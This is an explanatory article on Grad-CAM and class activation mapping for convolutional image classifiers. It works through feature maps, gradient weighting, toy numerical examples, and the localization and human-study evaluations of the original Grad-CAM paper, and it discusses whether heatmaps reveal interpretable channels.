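# Grad-CAM and related attribution maps, and whether feature-map channels are interpretable units

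## Feature maps, channels and the first class activation maps

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is a method for explaining the output of an image classifier. Given a photograph and a class such as "tiger cat", it produces a heatmap that is brightest over the regions that count most towards that class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Grad-CAM* as a generalization of class activation mapping (CAM), an older method that works on only one kind of network. Both methods produce attribution maps, which are images showing how much each part of the input contributed to the model's output. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, found 57 papers since 2016 that propose or analyse CAM-style maps, even though they searched only selected publishers and left out papers that only apply the technique.

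CAM and Grad-CAM build their heatmaps from a network's internal feature maps, so an account of them has to start there.

### From an image to feature maps

A convolutional neural network processes an image in layers. The image enters as a grid of pixels with three colour values each. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over that grid. At each position a filter multiplies the values inside a small window, often 3×3, by its trained weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through an activation function. The usual choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Following the definition that Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, give, and assuming that the filter moves one position at a time, filter $o$ produces at position $(i,j)$ the value

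$$c_{i,j,o} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{h}\sum_{w}\sum_{u=1}^{N} \theta_{h,w,u,o}\; f_{i+h,\,j+w,\,u}\Big)$$

Here $f$ is the layer's input, with $N$ values at each position; $h$ and $w$ run over the window; $\theta$ holds the filter's weights; and $\sigma$ is the ReLU. The filter uses the same weights at every position, producing a grid of activations called its feature map. A channel is one filter together with its feature map, so a layer with 512 filters has 512 channels. Springenberg and colleagues instead use "feature map" for the whole stack of grids, and many papers call a channel a unit or a neuron.

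Because of the sum over $u$, a filter beyond the first layer combines all the channels of the layer below, so each channel in a deep layer responds to a trained mixture of them. The formula does not require that mixture to match anything a person could name.

Feature maps preserve position because each output value depends only on a window around its own location, so the top left of the image affects the top left of the map. The grid shrinks through pooling, which replaces each small block of values with its maximum or average, or through a stride of two, which moves the filter two positions at a time. In VGG-16, a standard classifier from 2014, the last convolutional layer produces 14×14 maps, so each cell corresponds to a block 16 pixels wide in a 224×224 input. Each cell's value depends on a much larger area, its receptive field, because the windows of successive layers add up. Late layers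 therefore keep only rough positions. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, still consider it acceptable to enlarge such a small map and lay it over the image, since typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships.

The outputs of fully connected layers no longer correspond to places in the image. VGG-16 flattens its last grid into a list and feeds it to layers in which every output has a separate weight for every entry. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore expect the last convolutional layer to offer the best compromise, because it is deep enough to respond to object parts and still has a spatial grid.

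### What a gradient of the class score measures

The network computes one raw number per class, called the class score or logit, and a softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. The gradient of a class score is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each input value. Each derivative is the rate at which the score would change if that value changed slightly and the others stayed fixed. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes all of these derivatives in a single pass from the output back to the input.

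Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justify reading the gradient as a measure of importance by way of a linear approximation. The class score $S_c$ is a highly non-linear function of the image $I$, but close to a particular image $I_0$ it behaves almost like a linear one:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\Big|_{I_0}$$

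A small change to a pixel with a large entry in $w$ moves the score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues use the score before the softmax because a class probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. They give this reason for a companion technique, which generates an image that maximises a class score, but it also applies to explanations of a single photograph.

A gradient measures how sensitive a score is to an input, which is different from how much the input contributed to the score. Draelos and Carin illustrate this with a regression $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Its gradient consists of the coefficients $w_1$ and $w_2$, but the contributions to a particular prediction are the products $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$. If $w_1$ is 3 and $x_1$ is 0, the gradient with respect to $x_1$ is 3 but $x_1$ contributes zero. The gap can be wider in a deep network because the coefficients hold only near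 the given image. Eshghi and colleagues list this as the weakness common to gradient-based maps, since a gradient can vanish or saturate, or highlight features that would change the score quickly but did not cause it.

### Pixel-level maps and their indifference to the class

The earliest gradient methods carried the signal all the way back to the pixels.

The input gradient of Simonyan and colleagues applies the formula above directly. For each pixel, they take the derivative of the class score with respect to the pixel's three colour values and display the largest of the three magnitudes.

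Guided backpropagation, from Springenberg and colleagues, changes the backward pass at each ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the backward signal wherever the ReLU's input was negative, and guided backpropagation also blocks it wherever the signal itself is negative. This makes the images much sharper, but Springenberg and colleagues note that the result is no longer a true gradient.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan et al., 2017) proposed integrated gradients, a method that addresses the gap between sensitivity and contribution. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real image, accumulates the gradients along the way, and multiplies each pixel's total by how much that pixel changed. These attributions add up to the difference between the model's output on the image and its output on the baseline, a property called completeness.

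These pictures can look convincing yet barely change when they are made for a different class. Selvaraju and colleagues found that guided backpropagation produced nearly identical pictures for "cat" and "dog" on a photograph that contained both animals. They also chose images with exactly two object categories from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with labelled objects, made a map for one category and asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of the two it depicted. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The workers were correct in 44.44% of cases with guided backpropagation and in 53.33% with deconvolution, a similar method that blocks only the negative signals.

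Measurements that don't rely on human judges give similar results. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) measured the correlation between the maps for the classes a model was most and least confident of. Guided backpropagation did worst of the methods compared, and its maps for "cat" and "bed" on one image were almost the same. However, a method can produce different maps for different classes without the maps being good. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) compared methods by the distance between their maps for two classes, and one method scored large distances on some images only because its map for one of the classes was entirely blank.

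The early layers are part of the explanation. In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) found that networks trained on PASCAL VOC and on ImageNet, the standard collection of over a million labelled photographs, learn features that are less class-specific closer to the input. Signals for "cat" and "dog" leave the final layer with different values, but on the way back they pass through the same edge and texture filters. They also pass through the same ReLUs, which are open or shut depending on the image, whichever class the user chose. Draelos and Carin add that pixel-level gradients break up into something like white noise, which hides the remaining differences.

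The display also hides differences between classes, so the image barely changes even though the derivatives differ. Simonyan and colleagues keep only magnitudes, so a pixel that raises the cat score and lowers the dog score by the same amount is equally bright in both maps. Integrated gradients keeps the sign, but with a black baseline it multiplies every attribution by the pixel's brightness, so the photograph is visible in the map for every class.

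### Class activation mapping

In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) stopped at the last convolutional layer instead of tracing the network's output back to the pixels. They used a network whose final layers are simple enough to analyze by hand.

That ending has two steps. Global average pooling replaces each feature map with a single number, its mean over all positions. A linear layer then computes each class score as a weighted sum of these means. Write $f_k(x,y)$ for the activation of channel $k$ at position $(x,y)$, $Z$ for the number of positions and $w_k^c$ for the weight that connects channel $k$ to class $c$. Leaving out the bias, which Zhou and colleagues set to zero, the class score is

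$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)$$

Both sums are finite, so their order does not matter, and exchanging them gives

$$S_c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y), \qquad M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$$

$M_c$, the class activation map, assigns a number to every position, and the mean of those numbers equals the class score. (Zhou and colleagues pool with a sum where later papers use the mean, which changes only a constant factor.) To display the map, Zhou and colleagues enlarge it to the size of the image.

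A toy case with two channels on a 2×2 grid shows the arithmetic. Suppose channel 1 responds to a cat's face in the top left corner and channel 2 to two wheels along the bottom:

$$f_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad f_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

Both means are 1. If the class "cat" has weights 3 and −1, its score is 2; if "car" has weights −1 and 2, its score is 1. The two maps are

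$$M_{cat} = \begin{bmatrix} 12 & 0 \\ -2 & -2 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad M_{car} = \begin{bmatrix} -4 & 0 \\ 4 & 4 \end{bmatrix}$$

and their means are 2 and 1, as they should be. The feature maps are the same for both classes. Only the channel weights differ, and that is enough to move the bright region from the face to the wheels. This is what makes CAM class-discriminative where the pixel-level pictures were not.

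The derivation only works for networks in which the convolutional feature maps go directly into global average pooling and then directly into a single linear layer. AlexNet and VGG end in several fully connected layers, so Zhou and colleagues replaced those with a new 1,024-channel convolutional layer, a pooling layer and a single linear layer, and trained the networks further on ImageNet. They also removed some late convolutional layers to get finer maps, of 13×13 or 14×14 positions. After these changes, VGG's top prediction was wrong on 33.4% of validation images, up from 31.2%, and AlexNet's on 51.1%, up from 42.6%. Adding two convolutional layers to AlexNet brought its error back down to 44.9%. GoogLeNet already ended in average pooling, but its map was only 7×7, and making it finer raised the error from 31.9% to 35.0%.

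Later networks of the ResNet family have the required ending by design, so they need no modification. Models that write captions or answer questions about an image do not have it. Vision transformers have no convolutional feature maps. According to Eshghi and colleagues, they have patch tokens and attention matrices instead, and anyone designing a CAM-style method has to choose which of these to use. Grad-CAM removes the restriction for convolutional networks by estimating the channel weights from gradients. This requires no retraining, but the exact sum no longer holds in most architectures.

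### Position claims and content claims

Someone who sees a heatmap highlight the wheels of a car might draw two conclusions. The first is that the model used this region to compute the score for "car". The second is that a channel somewhere in the network detects wheels and is responsible for the bright patch.

The position claim has a solid basis for CAM because the value at each cell is, by algebra, that cell's share of the class score. Applying the claim to the image still needs some care, because a cell's receptive field extends well beyond the block of pixels that the enlarged map colours in. Zhou and colleagues also tested their maps against hand-drawn boxes around objects. They drew a box around the largest bright region and counted an image as correct if any of five guesses had the right label and box. On ImageNet validation images, the refined GoogLeNet had an error of 43.0%, compared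 with 50.6% for boxes from the input gradient. This test measures how well the maps locate objects, so a model that recognised cars by the road beneath them would score poorly even if its map were faithful.

Zhou and colleagues expect each channel to respond to some visual pattern, which would make $f_k$ a map of where that pattern is present. They rank the channels by their weight for a class and look at the images that activate each one most. They report channels that detect dog faces and body fur for "lakeland terrier", and channels that detect sofas, tables and fireplaces for "living room". They conclude that the network learns a bag of words, in which each word is one such channel.

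The derivation of the map makes no use of any of this. Take the toy network again and replace channel 1 with a channel $g_1 = f_1 + f_2$, which responds to cat faces and wheels alike, while channel 2 stays as it was. Change the weights to 3 and −4 for "cat" and to −1 and 3 for "car". Every class score is the same as before, and so is every cell of both heatmaps:

$$3\begin{bmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{bmatrix} - 4\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 12 & 0 \\ -2 & -2 \end{bmatrix}$$

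Inspecting the heatmap cannot show whether the network has a channel that responds only to faces or one that also responds to other things. Even a perfectly faithful map is therefore not evidence that the channels used to compute it have nameable meanings.

The inference also fails in the other direction, because a channel can be interpretable without showing where the evidence for a class lies. A channel might respond to every wheel in a million photographs and to nothing else, and still have a weight of zero for "car". Even when the channels are well understood, a method that weights them badly can highlight regions the model did not use. Draelos and Carin attribute this fault to Grad-CAM itself.

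The two claims call for different experiments. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) ran both in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, some of the earliest work on visualizing these networks. They used deconvolution to show which inputs excite individual feature maps, and separately covered parts of an image to see how the classifier's output changed. Covering the wheels tests whether the model needs that region. Testing whether a channel detects wheels requires following that channel across many images, including those where it responds and there is no wheel. For each channel, Zhou and colleagues show the images that produce its strongest responses, which leaves open what else activates it.

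## Computing a Grad-CAM map and what it shows about where a network looks

CAM takes its channel weights from the linear layer at the end of the network, while Grad-CAM estimates them from gradients. This requires one forward pass and a backward pass that stops at a convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues report that Grad-CAM is typically an order of magnitude more efficient than methods that rerun the network on many altered copies of the image.

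### The procedure

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a recent textbook, teaches the method in essentially its original form. Written out in full, it has seven steps:

1. Choose a class $c$ and a convolutional layer. The usual choices are the class score $S_c$ before the softmax and the last convolutional layer.
2. Run the image forward through the network and keep the feature maps $f_k$ of that layer.
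3. Set the gradient at the output to 1 for class $c$ and to 0 for every other class, then backpropagate as far as the chosen layer. This gives one derivative for each channel at each position.
4. Average each channel's derivatives over all $Z$ positions. The result is the channel weight $\alpha_k^c$.
5. Multiply every feature map by its channel weight and add up the products.
6. Apply a ReLU, which sets negative cells to zero.
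7. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation and normalize the values so that they fit a colour scale.

In symbols, steps 4 to 6 are

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)}, \qquad L_c(x,y) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c\, f_k(x,y)\Big)$$

The channel weight measures how the class score changes when a feature map increases by the same small amount at every position. Simonyan and colleagues made the same kind of local linear approximation for pixels, but Grad-CAM uses one coefficient per channel instead of one per pixel. Grad-CAM then multiplies the weight by the activation $f_k(x,y)$, so a channel adds nothing at positions where its activation is zero, however large its weight.

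### A worked example

Take a layer with two channels on a 2×2 grid. The forward pass produces the feature maps

$$f_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad f_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

and the backward pass produces the derivatives

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_1} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_2} = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

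Averaging over the four positions gives channel weights of 0.5 and −0.25. The weighted sum and the heatmap are then

$$0.5 f_1 - 0.25 f_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 1.5 & -0.5 \\ 0.5 & -0.5 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad L_c = \begin{bmatrix} 1.5 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

Dividing by the maximum turns 1.5 into 1 and 0.5 into 0.33, so the picture is brightest at the top left and dimmer below. Bilinear interpolation fills the space between cells with intermediate values. For example, halfway between the two top cells, the enlarged map has the value 0.75 before normalization, which no cell in the grid had. The soft outlines of a typical Grad-CAM picture come from interpolation and carry no information about the network.

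Averaging gives the second channel a negative weight that applies in the right-hand column, even though the derivatives there are zero. The channel's only non-zero derivative is at the top left, where its activation is zero. Rebuffi and colleagues point out that every position receives the same gradient vector regardless of what its receptive field contains, a fault the next section discusses.

### Choosing the score and the layer

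Most CAM-style methods use the score before the softmax, but *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes the choice as still debated. The maps differ because the softmax makes each probability depend on the scores of all the classes. Write $p_c$ for the probability of class $c$ and $M_c$ for its weighted sum of feature maps before the ReLU. Differentiating the softmax gives, for a map of the probability,

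$$M_c^{\text{prob}} = p_c\Big(M_c - \sum_j p_j M_j\Big)$$

The probability map therefore combines the score maps of all classes, a result that *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* states as a theorem. It shows what favours class $c$ over the other classes, so a region can be highlighted merely because it counts against another class.

The formula also shows that the whole map fades towards zero as $p_c$ approaches 1, because the sum inside the bracket approaches $M_c$. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) counted such cases and found that Grad-CAM's maps were nearly blank when the network's output probability was close to 1. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) concludes that Grad-CAM may work better with the score before the softmax for this reason. Methods that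 accumulate gradients along a path, such as integrated gradients, may give more robust results with probabilities.

Grad-CAM works for any number the network computes from the feature maps by differentiable steps, not just a class score. The number could be the log probability of a caption, for example, or the score of an answer to a question.

Grad-CAM maps from earlier layers can show finer spatial detail but are less specific to the class. Selvaraju and colleagues drew maps for "tiger cat" at different depths of AlexNet and VGG-16. The maps located the cat progressively less well at earlier layers, which have smaller receptive fields and respond to local features. In a 200-layer ResNet, maps from the last set of residual blocks separated the cat from the dog, but maps from earlier sets, which work at a different resolution, did not. Neighbouring layers mostly gave similar maps, with large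 changes where the network reduces the resolution of its feature maps. ResNets with 18 and 50 layers showed the same trend.

These comparisons were made by eye, and the standard was whether the bright region fell on the animal. They suggest that the last layer's map is the easiest to connect with an object, but a scattered map from an earlier layer could still accurately show what that layer contributed. The last layer's map is also coarse, with only 14×14 cells in VGG-16, and Selvaraju and colleagues suspect that this is why their maps missed the thin frames of bicycles.

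### What the ReLU and the normalization discard

The ReLU removes every position where the weighted sum is negative. Selvaraju and colleagues justify this by their interest in features that raise the score, and they expect negative positions to belong to other objects in the image. The discarded values can be recovered by flipping the sign of the gradients before averaging. In the worked example the channel weights become −0.5 and 0.25, and the map becomes

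$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}$$

which marks the right-hand column as evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues call this a counterfactual explanation, because removing what is in those regions should make the model more confident of the class. That is a prediction about the network, and someone who wants to rely on it can test it by covering the region.

Normalization discards something else. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) gives the two versions in use for CAM:

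$$\frac{\max(0, M)}{M_{\max}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{M - M_{\min}}{M_{\max} - M_{\min}}$$

After a ReLU, the lowest cell is usually zero and the two formulas agree. Without the ReLU, they can differ a lot. In the worked example, the bottom left cell is 0.33 under the first formula and 0.5 under the second. The second formula also gives the strongest evidence against the class the colour that means "no evidence".

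Both formulas remove the overall size of the map. If every value in the example were a thousand times smaller, the picture would be identical. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) notes that the range of values differs considerably between images, so the same colour in two pictures may represent different amounts of evidence. One extreme cell can also push all the others into a narrow band of the colour scale, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that they then look about equally important. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) proposes dividing a set of maps by one shared value, preferably the 99th percentile over the set, which is less sensitive to outliers than the maximum. Comparing two images, two classes or two versions of a model requires a shared scale like this, or at least the raw maximum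 printed beside each picture.

Some software adds a small constant to the denominator when normalizing a map, to avoid dividing by zero. A map whose range is smaller than that constant then stays dark. This is why the maps of near-certain predictions look faded in *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization*. Without the constant, normalization would have stretched them to full brightness.

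A Grad-CAM map can highlight the right object even when the network assigns that object's class almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues showed this with an adversarial image, which contains small changes designed to fool a network. They altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 assigned "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell from 0.4 to about $10^{-20}$, and that of "tiger cat" fell from 0.2 to less than $10^{-16}$. The maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the correct animals, and the map for "airliner" highlighted the background.

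Selvaraju and colleagues take this as a sign that Grad-CAM is fairly robust to adversarial noise. It also means that Grad-CAM can produce a clear, well-placed map for "boxer" even when the network assigns that class almost no probability. A Grad-CAM map shows where the evidence for a chosen class lies, so the probabilities are needed to tell whether the network gave that class any weight in its decision.

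### Agreement with CAM

On networks that CAM can handle, Grad-CAM gives the same map up to a constant factor, apart from the ReLU. In such a network, the class score is the sum of the feature maps' means, each multiplied by its weight $w_k^c$. The derivative of that score with respect to a single activation is therefore $w_k^c/Z$ at every position. Since $\alpha_k^c$ is the average of these derivatives, it also equals $w_k^c/Z$. The weighted sum of feature maps is then the class activation map $M_c$ divided by $Z$, and normalization removes this factor.

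The cat and car network from the previous section can serve as a check. Its weights for "cat" were 3 and −1 on a grid of four cells, so Grad-CAM's channel weights are 0.75 and −0.25, and the weighted sum is

$$\begin{bmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 \end{bmatrix}$$

Each cell in this map is a quarter of the matching cell in the CAM map, and this map's cells add up to the class score of 2. The ReLU then sets the bottom row to zero, and the remaining cells add up to 3. So even here, the finished heatmap no longer accounts for the whole score. It shows the evidence for the cat but leaves out the evidence against it.

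Selvaraju and colleagues report identical localization errors for CAM and Grad-CAM on GoogLeNet, which ends in the layers CAM requires. This agrees with the algebra. For networks with this ending, the claim about position has the same basis for Grad-CAM as for CAM. In VGG-16 and other networks with several layers after the convolutions, the derivatives vary from position to position, so their average no longer matches the derivative at each position, and the claim depends on experiments.

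### Guided Grad-CAM

A 14×14 heatmap can show that the evidence for "tiger cat" lies on the cat, but not whether the network used its stripes. To add detail, Selvaraju and colleagues enlarge the heatmap, multiply it pixel by pixel by the guided backpropagation map of the same image, and call the result Guided Grad-CAM. For "tiger cat", it shows stripes, eyes and pointed ears, and leaves out the dog in the image. Deconvolution can replace guided backpropagation, but it produced more artefacts.

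In Guided Grad-CAM, the heatmap determines which region remains visible, and that region changes with the class. Guided backpropagation supplies the fine lines inside the region, and as the previous section described, it produces nearly the same lines for every class. These lines make the picture easier to read than the heatmap alone, but stripes in it are weak evidence that the network used stripes to recognise a tiger cat. A sharp texture on the cat would appear in the picture even if the class score depended only on the animal's outline.

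### Finding objects in ImageNet photographs

The largest quantitative test in the original work measures how well the maps locate objects when the networks are trained only on image labels. For each predicted class, Selvaraju and colleagues made a Grad-CAM map, kept the pixels above 15% of its maximum, and drew a box around the largest connected patch. Both the label and the box had to be right, as in the test by Zhou and colleagues. They compared Grad-CAM with CAM, the input gradient of Simonyan and colleagues, and contrastive marginal winning probability (c-MWP), a method that passes a probability down through the network from the class to the image. All figures are error percentages on the ImageNet validation images.

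| Network | Method | Top-1 label error | Top-1 localization error | Top-5 localization error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | 30.38 | 56.51 | 46.41 |
| VGG-16, modified | CAM | 33.40 | 57.20 | 45.14 |
| VGG-16 | Input gradient | 30.38 | 61.12 | 51.46 |
| VGG-16 | c-MWP | 30.38 | 70.92 | 63.04 |
| AlexNet | Grad-CAM | 44.2 | 68.3 | 56.6 |
| AlexNet | c-MWP | 44.2 | 92.6 | 89.2 |
| GoogLeNet | Grad-CAM | 31.9 | 60.09 | 49.34 |
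| GoogLeNet | CAM | 31.9 | 60.09 | 49.34 |

Grad-CAM clearly localizes objects better than the input gradient and c-MWP. Its lead over CAM on VGG-16 comes from keeping the better classifier, because the localization error includes every image that the network mislabelled. Among images with a correct top-1 label, CAM's boxes were slightly more accurate, with 35.7% wrong compared with 37.5% for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM still has a practical advantage because it requires no retraining. Zhou and colleagues' best CAM network, which learned localization from image labels alone, reached a top-5 error of 37.1% on the test images, close to the 34.2% of an AlexNet trained with full supervision.

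Selvaraju and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time and measured the top-1 localization error again:

| Version | Top-1 localization error (%) |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 59.65 |
| Without the ReLU on the weighted sum | 74.98 |
| Absolute values of the gradients | 58.19 |
| Maximum of the gradients in place of their average | 59.96 |
| Backward pass of deconvolution | 83.95 |
| Backward pass of guided backpropagation | 59.14 |

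The baseline of 59.65 differs from the 56.51 in the first table because the two evaluations used different image crops, so figures can be compared only within the same evaluation.

Removing the ReLU makes localization 15 points worse. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that negative values mark confusion between several classes in the image. The size of the drop may also reflect how the software rescaled the maps. A cutoff at 15% of the raw maximum excludes negative cells with or without a ReLU, so the boxes should hardly change. But if the software first rescales the map to run from 0 at its lowest value to 1 at its highest, a cell with the value 0 in the worked example without its ReLU would move up to 0.25 and end up inside the box. This is an inference from the arithmetic, but it suggests that the ReLU and the normalization should be judged together.

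Two of the changes lowered the error. With absolute gradients, the channel weights in the worked example become 0.5 and 0.25, and the map highlights the right-hand column even though it counts against the class. This change still lowered the error by about 1.5 points. Selvaraju and colleagues remark that the maps looked a bit worse and that the test does not fully capture class discrimination, because most ImageNet images contain only one class. Using the backward pass of guided backpropagation lowered the error slightly but also made the maps less class-discriminative. A map can therefore score better on this test by covering more of the main object, whichever class the user asked about.

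A Grad-CAM map can lose points for missing part of an object even when it faithfully shows what the network uses. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps as starting regions for training a segmentation network, which labels every pixel. On PASCAL VOC 2012, the result had an intersection over union (the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together) of 49.6, compared with 44.6 when the starting regions came from CAM. In one failure, the segmentation covered only the faces of two people and missed their clothes. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that faces may be what best distinguishes people from other classes. If so, the map correctly showed what the network relied on, even though it didn't cover the whole person.

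*Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, a later review, calls the task ill-posed. It also found that using 5 to 10 fully annotated images per class to tune such methods often gives significantly worse results than training on those images directly. Localization error can reveal that a map has nothing to do with the object, but it cannot show that the network used the region the map marks.

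### The pointing game

A second test, the pointing game, avoids the box and its threshold. The experimenter names an object in the image and checks whether the brightest point of the map lies on it. This version never penalises a method for producing a confident map for an absent object. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore made maps for a network's top five predictions and rejected a prediction when its map's maximum fell below a threshold. Correctly rejecting an absent class counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP 60.30%.

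The rejection rule uses the raw maximum, which normalization removes. This value helps separate present from absent objects, which is another reason to report it. Like the box evaluation, the pointing game compares maps with human annotations of objects, so it has the same limits when used to test faithfulness.

### What people can read from the maps

In the crowd-worker study described in the previous section, multiplying the pictures by the Grad-CAM heatmap raised the share of correct answers from 44.44% to 61.23% for guided backpropagation and from 53.33% to 60.37% for deconvolution. The study had 43 workers and used 90 image-category pairs, with four kinds of picture for each pair and nine ratings per picture.

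The improvement supports the claim that the heatmap adds information about the class. But workers still chose the wrong category in nearly four cases out of ten, and they saw only the combined pictures, not the heatmap alone. Rebuffi and colleagues ran a separate test without human judges, comparing VGG-16 maps for the most and least likely classes of the same image. Grad-CAM's two maps were negatively correlated, so regions bright in one tended to be dark in the other. They attribute this to the summing of channels, which acts as a vote for or against a class, and to opposed relationships that the network has learned between the two classes. The maps therefore change with the class, which is necessary but not sufficient for the method to be faithful.

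In a second study, 54 workers saw one visualization from AlexNet and one from VGG-16 and rated which model was more reliable, on a scale from −2 to +2. VGG-16 is the better classifier, with a mean average precision of 79.09 on PASCAL against 69.20 for AlexNet. The study included only images that both models had classified correctly, so the workers had to judge by the visualizations. On average, they favoured VGG-16 by 1.00 with guided backpropagation and by 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM.

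Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that such pictures can help people place trust in the model that generalizes better. However, workers already showed most of this preference with guided backpropagation, whose pictures barely depend on the class. Adding the heatmap increased the preference by 0.27 points on a scale spanning four points. The workers may have responded to a visible difference between the networks' pictures, such as cleaner lines, that has little to do with which parts of the image either network used. Because the experiment compared only two networks, it cannot separate the effect of reliability from that of other differences between AlexNet and VGG-16.

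### Comparison with covering parts of the image

To test faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues compared the maps with occlusion maps, which record how much the class score changes when a patch covers each part of the image in turn. Occlusion maps depend on the network's behaviour rather than on anyone's idea of where the object is, so they test faithfulness in a way that the boxes and crowd workers do not. Selvaraju and colleagues tried patches from 10×10 to 90×90 pixels and found 35×35 a good compromise between sharp and smooth results.

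Over 2,510 PASCAL images, the rank correlation between occlusion maps and Grad-CAM was 0.254. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two maps ranked the patches in the same order of importance, and 0 would mean that the rankings were unrelated. The correlation was 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.220 for c-MWP, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the model than the earlier methods.

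The ranking supports that, but the correlations are low. At 0.254, Grad-CAM's ranking of image regions only weakly predicts how they would rank by the change in score when covered. CAM requires a modified network, and on that network Grad-CAM would have produced the same map apart from the ReLU. The difference between Grad-CAM's 0.254 and CAM's 0.208 may therefore come from the network or the treatment of negative values as much as from gradient weighting. Occlusion is also an imperfect reference, as the section on checking maps against known answers discusses.

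### Captions and questions

Grad-CAM works on captioning models, which lack the linear layer that CAM needs. Selvaraju and colleagues took captions that a second model, DenseCap, had written for particular boxes in an image, and mapped which regions supported each caption in a captioning model that had not been trained on boxes. They then divided each map's mean brightness inside the box by its mean brightness outside, which gives 1 for a uniformly bright map. The ratio was 3.27 for Grad-CAM, 2.32 for guided backpropagation and 6.38 for Guided Grad-CAM.

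Single words were harder to localize. For 1,000 images from COCO, a collection of photographs with labelled objects, the brightest point of the map for a word such as "bicycle" fell on the matching object in 30.0% of cases. A miss could come from a poor map or from a model that produced the word from the rest of the sentence and the general scene, and this experiment gives no way to distinguish the two.

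The correlation with occlusion was much higher for a model that answers questions about images, at 0.60 for Grad-CAM and 0.42 for guided backpropagation. When the model was asked about the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for "red" highlighted its red lower part and the map for "yellow" highlighted its yellow cap. Faithfulness seems to vary a lot with the model and the task, so a correlation measured on one classifier may not hold for another network.

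An earlier study by some of the same researchers had recorded where people looked in an image to answer a question. Over 1,374 question-image pairs, the rank correlation between these human maps and Grad-CAM maps for the same model was only 0.136. Grad-CAM's correlation with occlusion was far higher, so the mismatch more likely arose because the model and people relied on different regions than because the maps misrepresented the model.

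### Mistakes, and a classifier that relied on faces

Selvaraju and colleagues also applied Guided Grad-CAM to photographs that VGG-16 had misclassified, making one map for the predicted class and one for the correct class. In one example, the network predicted "sandbar" and the map for that class highlighted the foreground, while the map for the correct label, "volcano", still highlighted the volcano. They conclude that predictions which seem unreasonable can have reasonable explanations. The maps make it easy for a viewer to suggest such an explanation, but these examples included no test of whether it was the real cause.

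In their experiment on doctors and nurses, Selvaraju and colleagues went further and acted on what the maps suggested. They trained VGG-16 to distinguish the two professions, using the top 250 images of each from a popular image search engine. The classifier did well on validation images from the same source but reached only 82% accuracy on a test set balanced by gender. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hair, and the classifier labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. The researchers counted the search images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

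They then added male nurses and female doctors to the training images while keeping the number per class the same. The retrained network reached 90% on the balanced test set, and in their examples its maps now highlighted the white coat, the stethoscope and the short sleeves.

This is the best evidence in the original work that a Grad-CAM map can be useful, since the maps led to a hypothesis, the hypothesis led to a change in the data, and accuracy improved. But it is only one case with a few example images. The retraining tests the hypothesis about gender more directly than it tests the maps, because more balanced training images could have raised accuracy even if the first maps had been partly wrong. Sorting the errors by gender would also have exposed the problem.

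The maps alone could not show which feature of the face the network used. A bright patch on a face marks only a position, so it fits equally well with a network that responds to gender, age, a smile or the absence of a surgical mask. The inference that the network responded to gender came from the pattern of errors and the count of the training images.

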